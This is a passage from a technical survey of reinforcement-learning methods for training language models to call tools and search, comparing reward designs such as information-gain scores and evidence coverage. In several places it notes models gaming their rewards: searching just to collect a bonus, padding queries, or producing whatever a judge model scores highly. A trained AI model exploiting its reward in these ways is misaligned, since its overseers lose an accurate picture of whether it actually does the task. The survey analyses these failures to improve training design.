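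Feng and colleagues also show the model repairing its own code. In a problem about coins, a program failed because it called an undefined function. The model identified the omission and wrote a version that ran. Toolformer never learned to retry, but ReTool returns error messages to the model and lets it continue. The imitation data had no explicit examples of such repairs, but the original model may already have been able to make them, and one case can't show that RL created the skill.

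### Trial calls and self-made tasks in 2026

ToolMaster, the system in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, trains models to use tools they have never used before. In its training examples, the teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.1, first makes trial calls to test what a tool accepts and returns, then solves the task, correcting its errors as it goes. The student imitates the teacher's trajectories for 1,500 requests, but only those that succeed and follow the instructions.

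The model then trains with GRPO on another 800 requests, making four attempts at each. An attempt earns one point for the right format and another if a stronger model judges that it solved the request. On StableToolBench, a test covering many different services, the original Qwen2.5-7B solved 43.4% of requests. Imitation alone raised this to 59.7%, RL alone to 58.5%, and the two together to 66.4%.

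The gains from demonstrations and RL therefore partly overlap, since each adds 15 or 16 points alone but only 7 or 8 after the other. These results don't suggest that either stage makes the other unnecessary. Trial calls also contributed. When the demonstrations went straight to the solution, the model scored 61.5% even with RL.

*Tool-R0* uses no demonstrations or supplied tasks. It trains two copies of one model separately with GRPO. One copy, the generator, writes a user request, a list of invented tools and the correct call, and the other, the solver, learns to produce that call. People still choose the subject areas and settings such as the number of tools.

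The solver tries each task eight times, and the generator's difficulty reward is highest if the solver succeeds between 25% and 75% of the time. The generator gets no difficulty reward for a task the solver never solves, because the task may be faulty. Favoring tasks of intermediate difficulty suits GRPO, since a group of attempts provides no learning signal if all succeed or all fail.

This procedure still uses filtering, but now to select tasks. In each of three rounds, the generator writes 10,000 tasks. A program removes near-duplicates and tasks on which the solver's attempts don't agree with the generator's call, and the solver trains on 2,000 of the remaining tasks.

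*Tool-R0* raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's average score on five tool-calling benchmarks from 24.9% to 47.8%. The same model scored between 43.6% and 46.1% when trained on four existing datasets of 4,000 to 210,000 examples. With a fixed generator, the score was 41.7%, so adapting the tasks to the solver added about six points.

The result is impressive for a model without any supplied tasks, but its lead over the best dataset is under two points. The larger 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained only 4.5 points. The solver earns its reward by agreeing with the generator's call, and no tool has to run. If both copies share a misunderstanding, the solver is rewarded for it, an old danger of self-training. The benchmarks check the form of calls, not whether a model can complete a task with real tools.

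### How rewards shape the habit of calling

A reward for correct answers can change how often a model calls tools, even when the reward doesn't depend directly on tool calls. Search-R1's model searched more as training went on because searching helped it answer. An accidental association can have the same effect, as when Yang and colleagues' agent learned to search whenever it saw a meaningless tag.

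Other reward functions give the model credit directly for making tool calls. SIGHT scores an answer by how well its words overlap with the known answer, then adds 0.1 if the model searched at least once. A completely wrong answer gets no bonus, so the model can't raise its score by searching and then ignoring the question.

GRPO can magnify the bonus, which is small compared with the reward of 1 for a perfect answer. Suppose all four attempts at an easy question are correct and two of them include a search. Their rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The attempts with a search therefore get an advantage of +1 and those without get −1, the same as if the attempts without a search had been wrong. On questions the model can always answer without searching, it learns only from the bonus, so it learns to search.

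SIGHT's search counts are compatible with this. Its 7-billion-parameter model averages 1.11 searches on questions that need a single fact, so it seems rarely to rely on memory alone. However, the bonus rewards only one search, and SIGHT averaged 1.59 searches per question overall, compared with 2.11 for Search-R1 in the same tests. It was also slightly more accurate, at 40.7% against 38.1%. Hints during training against repeating a query probably explain part of the difference in searches. Zhong and colleagues' ablations varied other parts of the system, so the effect of the bonus alone is unknown.

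Tool-R0 penalises extra calls by dividing the solver's accuracy reward by 1 + 0.25n, where n is the number of calls beyond those in the generator's solution. One extra call reduces a perfect score from 1 to 0.8, and two reduce it to 0.67. This discourages wasted calls if the generator's solution is efficient, but it also penalises a sensible check. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* raises the related concern that when RL rewards accurate calls, as some earlier methods do, a model can raise its accuracy by trying fewer things and may then cope badly with an unfamiliar tool.

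### The price of fresh attempts

RL runs the model and its tools throughout training, whereas a filter can finish all its tool calls before training starts. ReTool needed a pool of isolated programs running in parallel so that slow code would not hold up the rest. TRICE avoided this overhead by collecting responses in advance, but it never trained on the model's current mistakes.

Exploring with live tools is also risky if a call can change something. With ToolMaster, this risk continues after training, because the finished model still tests unfamiliar tools before using them. Its developers recommend safeguards or an isolated environment, and note that the extra calls slow the model down.

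RL also needs a reward for every attempt. Maths and factual questions have known answers, but ToolMaster relies on another model to judge attempts, so its student may learn to produce whatever that model scores highly, even if it is wrong. A curated dataset can also contain mistakes, but people can inspect it before training. RL generates new attempts during training, faster than anyone can read them.

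### Why imitation usually comes first

TRICE, ReTool and ToolMaster all begin with supervised examples. A model that almost never writes a valid call almost never earns a reward for one, so RL has little to reinforce. A modest number of examples may be enough to solve this problem. When *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) repeated ReTool's procedure for comparison, it used 2,000 maths solutions from ReTool's developers for the supervised stage.

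Search-R1 shows that some models can skip this stage. *ReSearch* (2025) also uses GRPO to teach a model to combine reasoning and search, without supervised reasoning steps. A search query is a line of ordinary text, which modern models can probably write from a description. An unfamiliar service with several required arguments is easier to call incorrectly, but ToolMaster's model still gained 15 points on such services from RL alone.

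RL has therefore replaced one-off filtering as the last stage of training, but it has replaced imitation to a lesser extent. Hu and colleagues likewise regard prompting, supervised training and RL as complementary, and expect working systems to combine them. Supervised training can also follow RL. In *Tool-R0*, fine-tuning the model on ToolACE's curated examples after three rounds of self-play gave better results than either kind of training alone.

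## Later uses of the improvement test in rewards and data selection

A reward for the final answer doesn't show which search helped. If a model answers correctly after three searches, GRPO raises the probability of all three queries, even if only one of them found the decisive document. Another attempt may reach the same answer through vaguer queries and earn the same reward. When every attempt fails, an attempt that found the right document but misread it gets no credit for the search.

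Toolformer's loss filter avoided this problem by scoring each call on how much its result improved the model's predictions. Researchers have since returned to this test to train search agents, usually by measuring how much a search raises the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. When used as a reward in RL, this measure is called an information-gain reward.

### The reward in IG-Search

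Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, trained a model that searches Wikipedia, summarises what it finds, and repeats this until it gives an answer. Let ℓ(y | C) be the average log-probability per token that the model gives to a text y in a context C, and let a be the correct answer. The score for one search is

IG = ℓ(a | retrieved documents) − average of ℓ(a | random documents).

The random documents and the model's summaries of them come from searches for other questions in the same training batch. The program tries three such replacements and averages the results. The rest of the context, including the query, stays the same. The score is a log-likelihood ratio for one particular answer, not information gain as information theory defines it, despite its name.

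Toolformer's score has nearly the same form. Since loss is negative log-probability, its L⁻ − L⁺ equals

ℓ(next words | call and result) − max[ℓ(next words | no call), ℓ(next words | call without result)],

where ℓ now gives more weight to the tokens nearest the call. The two methods differ as follows:

| | Toolformer | IG-Search |
|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | The next five tokens of a web page | The known answer to a question |
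| Baseline | No call or an unanswered call, whichever predicts better | The same query with random documents |
| Use of the score | Keeps the call if the score reaches a margin | Gives a larger reward for a larger score |

Because IG-Search measures how well the model predicts the answer, it can give a search credit even if the model takes several more steps before answering. But it needs questions with known answers.

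The context with random documents also contains the query, so a query isn't rewarded merely for wording that hints at the answer. Toolformer's comparison with an unanswered call had the same effect. The random documents also control for the effect of adding any passage at all, which Toolformer did not do.

Average accuracy was 43.0% when Liang and colleagues used random documents as the control, but 40.3% when they removed the documents and summary instead of replacing them. The lower figure was no better than training without the information-gain reward. They attribute this to the difference in length between the two contexts that the reward compares. Toolformer's filter may have had a similar bias towards long results such as Wikipedia passages, although an RL experiment on question answering can't establish this for a filter on web text.

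### A worked example

One of the paper's examples asks who was the father of the father of modern experimental psychology. The answer is Maximilian Wundt, and the model searches twice:

| Query | ℓ with retrieved documents | ℓ with random documents | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| father of modern experimental psychology | −2.07 | −3.59 | 1.52 |
| Wilhelm Wundt father | −0.41 | −1.15 | 0.74 |

The first search multiplies the mean probability of the answer's tokens by about 4.6, and the second by about 2.1. The first scores higher because its documents already name Wilhelm Wundt's parents. The second finds the same fact again but still scores nearly half as much.

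GRPO gives the same advantage to every token the model wrote in an attempt. IG-Search adds 0.3 × IG / n to the advantage of each token in a query of n tokens. If the first query has six tokens, each gets an extra 0.3 × 1.52 / 6 = 0.076. Without the division by n, the model learned to write needlessly long queries because the bonus then applied to more tokens.

The extra term remains when all attempts at a question fail and the ordinary advantage is zero. In one such case, the question was who directed a prize-winning film. One attempt retrieved a document naming the correct director, Robert Zemeckis, but answered with the producer's name. Its first search scored 1.58, while a vague search for "best picture movies" in another attempt scored 0.08. All attempts failed on about 58% of the questions at the start of training and 10% at the end.

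### Corrections and results

A raw score can be negative for a good search when the model already knows the answer. In one example, the model was asked when the Eiffel Tower was completed. With random documents, it assigned the correct year, 1889, a mean token probability of about 84%. With the right document, which also mentioned 1887, the year construction began, the probability fell to about 66%. The search therefore scored −0.24, although its query was sensible and the document contained the answer.

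To prevent this, the program sets any score between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero. This rule affected 36% of searches at training step 50 and 28% at step 200. It removes misleading penalties, but a search that confirms something the model already confidently believes also gets no bonus. Toolformer's margin had the same effect.

The program also multiplies the remaining negative scores by 0.1. With full penalties, the model learned to avoid searching, and the average number of searches per attempt fell towards one instead of settling at about 1.85. Accuracy dropped to 39.1%, below the result without the information-gain reward. Finally, the program compresses scores above 3 logarithmically so that a few extreme values don't dominate training.

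Liang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B on seven question-answering benchmarks, four of which require facts from several documents. AutoRefine is the most informative baseline because IG-Search keeps AutoRefine's other rewards and adds the score for each search. Averaged over three training runs, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 40.5% with AutoRefine to 43.0% with IG-Search. The extra computation lengthened each training step by about 6.4%.

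IG-Search beats GiGPO, which gives credit to individual steps by comparing actions taken in identical situations, by an average of only 0.9 points across seven benchmarks. That average depends heavily on Bamboogle, a benchmark of just 125 questions on which GiGPO is far ahead. IG-Search leads on the other six by an average of about 4.7 points.

The reward for useful searches also reduced searching on questions that need a single fact, where one search was usually enough, even though it did not penalize the number of calls. IG-Search averaged 1.3 searches on these questions, compared with 2.0 for AutoRefine. On the harder questions the averages were similar, at 2.4 for IG-Search and 2.3 for AutoRefine.

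### Measuring the change from one turn to the next

Information Gain-based Policy Optimization, or IGPO (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), is an earlier method that does not use random documents. As Liang and colleagues describe it, IGPO rewards each turn by how much the log-probability of the correct answer has changed since the end of the previous turn. A turn includes the model's reasoning, its query and the results. To measure the probability, the program adds to the context a sentence saying that there is now enough information to answer, followed by the correct answer.

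The question about Wundt shows how the two rewards differ. The answer's log-probability was −2.07 after the first search and −0.41 after the second, so IGPO would give the second turn about 1.66, ignoring differences in how the methods prompt for the answer. IG-Search gives it only 0.74, because the log-probability rose to −1.15 even with random documents in place of the real ones. That rise of 0.92 probably came from the model's own reasoning and query, which identified Wilhelm Wundt's father as the person to look for.

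That reasoning was useful, so it may be worth rewarding. But IGPO's score can't distinguish a query that retrieves good evidence from one whose wording alone makes the answer more likely. IG-Search is better for training queries, while IGPO rewards the whole turn.

The published scores don't show which method works better. Liang and colleagues report average F1 scores (a measure of word overlap with the known answer) of 51.8 for IG-Search and 48.9 for IGPO on models of the same size. But they note that IGPO used Google Search, different training data and more attempts per question.

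Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *BiCAA* that repeating evidence can raise the probability of the answer, as the second Wundt search did. They therefore start with a reward much like IGPO's and add a test of whether a turn supports what the model writes next. The test divides the mean token probability of the model's next output with the current turn in the context by the mean with that turn removed. A search that repeats earlier evidence should have a low ratio, because the earlier turns already support the next step.

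Each ratio, taken relative to the average for that attempt, becomes a weight between 0.5 and 1.5. The weight multiplies a gain in answer probability and divides a loss. With a weight of 1.5, a gain of 0.6 becomes 0.9 and a loss of 0.6 shrinks to 0.4. A turn that doesn't change the answer's probability gets zero whatever its weight.

Like Toolformer's test, this ratio measures how well the model predicts the words that follow. However, the model wrote those words itself after seeing the search results, so the ratio may be high even if a result misled the model. Using the ratio only as a weight limits this risk.

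The tests used the same seven benchmarks, with Qwen2.5-7B. These versions differ only in the reward:

| Reward during training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 45.4 |
| Final answer and support for the next step | 47.5 |
| Final answer and gain in answer probability | 49.2 |
| All three | 53.0 |

The gain in answer probability adds 3.8 points, and weighting it by support adds another 3.8. BiCAA also scored higher than every other method with results on all seven benchmarks, including IGPO at 45.7, but Huang, Xu and colleagues took the other methods' scores from reports with different training conditions. In the table, a reward very similar to IGPO's scored 49.2, which suggests that differences in training account for several points.

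Their analysis supports the concern about repetition. They had GPT-5.6 label the searches in 300 attempts as useful, repeated or neither. Among searches that raised the answer's probability, 34.9% of those with a below-average weight were repeats, compared with 13.5% of those with an above-average weight. The version without the weights also searched more often as training continued, and by the end it repeated itself more than BiCAA did. The exact shares are uncertain because the labels come from another model, but the pattern is what we would expect from the Wundt example.

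The same kind of score can determine which attempts to generate. In *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues let the model start several searches for a question and then choose which to continue. They base a partial search's value v on the current probability of the correct answer and the latest rise in that probability. The chance of continuing a search is proportional to exp(γv), so if γ is 5, a partial search with a value of 0.6 is about seven times as likely to continue as one with a value of 0.2.

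This devotes more of a fixed budget to promising searches, while the reward still depends mainly on the final answer. Zhang and colleagues chose the signal after finding that successful attempts had accumulated much more information gain than failed ones during IGPO training. They report average improvements over the strongest baseline of 2.9% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 1.8% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The program still needs a known answer to choose among the searches.

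### Success rates in place of probabilities

A higher probability of the correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model will actually give it. Lee, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *PRInTS*, measured success directly. They had a model continue from the same point M times and counted how often it reached the correct answer. If mₜ is the share of correct answers after step t, the step's score is

gₜ = (mₜ − mₜ₋₁) × M / 2.

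If two of eight continuations succeed before a step and six succeed after it, the score is (0.75 − 0.25) × 8 / 2 = 2. This estimate avoids the Eiffel Tower problem as long as the model still gives the right answer, no matter how much its confidence falls. But it needs far more computation, because each continuation may involve further reasoning and tool calls. It is also coarse, since with eight continuations one chance success changes the estimated rate by 12.5 percentage points.

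In PRInTS, Lee and colleagues trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model to predict these scores, rather than using them to train the agent. At each step, the agent proposes four possible next steps and the predictor picks one before any tool runs. This avoids repeated attempts during use, and it also works with agents whose parameters a developer can't change.

The separate model raised Qwen3-32B's average accuracy on three sets of long search tasks from 29.5% to 38.8%. Some of that gain comes from having four proposals to choose from, since picking the one in which the agent was most confident gave 32.8%. A scorer trained on the same data to make only yes-or-no judgements reached 31.0%, so the graded scores seem to contribute to the gain. Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent already specialised in search, improved less, from 62.9% to 66.8%.

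More proposals did not always help. On the middle level of GAIA, one of the three sets, the gain grew to 8.9 points with eight proposals but shrank with 16. Lee and colleagues suggest that a larger pool of proposals is more likely to contain another search that looks informative, which the scorer then ranks above a step that would give the correct answer, so the agent keeps searching until it runs out of steps.

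*OpenVisTool* uses success rates to select training data, much as Toolformer used loss. Its tools work on images, for instance by enlarging a small part. A strong model writes the trajectories, and Qwen3.5-9B serves as a fixed test model. The test model first tries each question four times without tools, and the team keeps only questions that it answers correctly at most twice. It later makes four more attempts, this time with the recorded tool calls and their results included in its input. The tool calls generally count as useful if they raise the success rate by at least 0.25, or one more success in four attempts.

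Unlike Toolformer's test, the comparison does not include a call without its result. This could matter when the model must locate a button on a screen, because the coordinates in a request to enlarge an area may reveal where the button is, even without the enlarged image. Part of the measured benefit may then come from the teacher's choice of coordinates rather than from what the tool returned.

The team fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on differently filtered data with the same training budget. Requiring both a correct answer and a useful tool interaction worked best. Requiring only a correct answer lowered the score by 1.7 points, and requiring only usefulness lowered it by 3.4, so correctness was the more important condition. The screening for difficult questions may already have removed many pointless calls, leaving fewer for the usefulness test to remove.

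A replay experiment then examined the tool calls themselves. The team took the calls and results produced by the fine-tuned models, removed all reasoning and answers, and gave them to the original Qwen3.5-9B. Its accuracy on three benchmarks, in percent, was:

| Calls and results in view | OpenVisTool-Bench | Agentic-MME | VTC-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 32.7 | 30.1 |
| From the model trained on correct trajectories | 42.1 | 36.5 | 36.5 |
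| From the model trained on correct and useful trajectories | 44.5 | 37.7 | 38.1 |

Correctness alone gives most of the benefit, and the usefulness test adds 1.2 to 2.4 points. The result is consistent, but the replay used the same test model that had selected the training data. The evidence would be stronger if the calls had also helped a model from another family.

### Scoring a search without a known answer

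All of these methods require the correct answer during training, which rules out many of the tasks people give an assistant. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the correct answer with the model's own answers. The model attempts each question several times, and a program groups answers that mean the same thing. Each group gets a weight that depends on its size and on how strongly the retrieved documents support it.

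A group's weight is proportional to m · exp(ηs), where m is its share of the attempts, s is its evidence score, and η sets how much the evidence counts. Suppose five of eight attempts give answer A, with an evidence score of 0.2, and three give answer B, with a score of 0.9. If η is 1, B receives about 55% of the weight even though most attempts give A.

The reward for a turn is the rise in the log-probability of the answers in the attempt's own answer group, multiplied by that group's weight. If a single correct answer has all the weight, the reward is the same as the gain used with known answers. Hu, Dai and colleagues report better results on seven search benchmarks than methods that learn from the model's final answers without a known answer. They also report an average approaching that of a method rewarded for correct answers.

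The evidence score makes this safer than a majority vote, but the method still fails if the search results support the wrong answer, because the reward then reinforces searches that make the model more confident in that answer.

Training on ordinary text also avoids the need for known answers. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to write short thoughts while processing web text, and rewarded thoughts that made the following words more probable than other thoughts at the same place did. These thoughts contain no tool calls, but a search could in principle replace a thought, which would turn Toolformer's keep-or-drop test into a graded reward. None of the search and image methods above does this. Such a reward could be used on any amount of text, but like Toolformer's filter, it would favour agreement with a web page over truth.

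### Giving credit to the right search

A score for each search helps only if training applies it in the right place. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, tested this with signals that don't depend on the model's confidence. They built 14,000 questions, each with a record of the passages needed to answer it. Their coverage signal rewards each search that finds a new part of this evidence. A simpler signal rewards the first search whose results contain the answer as a string of text, even if the passage is about something else.

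They trained Qwen3-4B in several ways and tested it on seven benchmarks:

| Credit in addition to the final answer | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 51.25 |
| Coverage, for the whole attempt | 52.64 |
| Coverage, for the search that found the evidence | 54.34 |
| Coverage, shuffled between searches | 52.22 |
| Answer text, for the search that found it | 53.51 |
| Answer text, shuffled between searches | 50.39 |

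The shuffled versions give the same amounts of credit to searches in other attempts at the same question. This loses 2.1 points with coverage and 3.1 with answer text, and the answer-text result is worse than with no extra credit. Similarly, IG-Search did less well when it spread its bonus over the model's reasoning as well as the query, and BiCAA did slightly worse with shuffled weights than with no weights.

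The results also qualify the argument that information-gain rewards help when all attempts fail. Giving coverage credit only where all attempts had earned the same answer reward lowered performance by 2.27 points compared with giving it everywhere. Giving it only where the answer rewards differed lowered performance by only 0.32 points. Credit for individual searches therefore seems to help most where the final answers already provide some signal, although both restrictions also reduced the total amount of credit.

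One version of coverage gave credit for a fact only after the model had found the facts that lead to it. In the study's example, the question is which dynasty the father of a Burmese king who reigned from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. A search identifies the king and returns a passage giving the father's dynasty, but nothing it returns shows that this man is the king's father. The stricter version withholds credit for the dynasty until the model finds that link. With credit for individual searches, it averaged 52.96, compared with 54.34 for ordinary coverage. Rewarding evidence as soon as it appeared therefore worked better than requiring a complete chain, even though the model might not yet have found how the evidence connects to the question.

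Huang, Hou and colleagues did not test a reward based on the model's probabilities, so their results don't show whether information gain is better or worse than coverage. The answer-text signal would be a useful baseline for information gain, since it scored within a point of coverage and doesn't need annotated passages or extra runs of the model. They also used the seven benchmarks to make decisions during development, which may have somewhat inflated the gains.

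On 1,200 separate questions, coverage credit raised the average share of required evidence the model found from 27.5% to 32.0%, while the number of searches per question hardly changed, from 2.45 to 2.55. However, when the researchers compared questions with the same share of evidence found, the answers were not consistently better than after ordinary training, so there was little sign that the model had learned to use evidence better. The extra credit applied only to the words of its queries, so only the final answer trained it to use the results.
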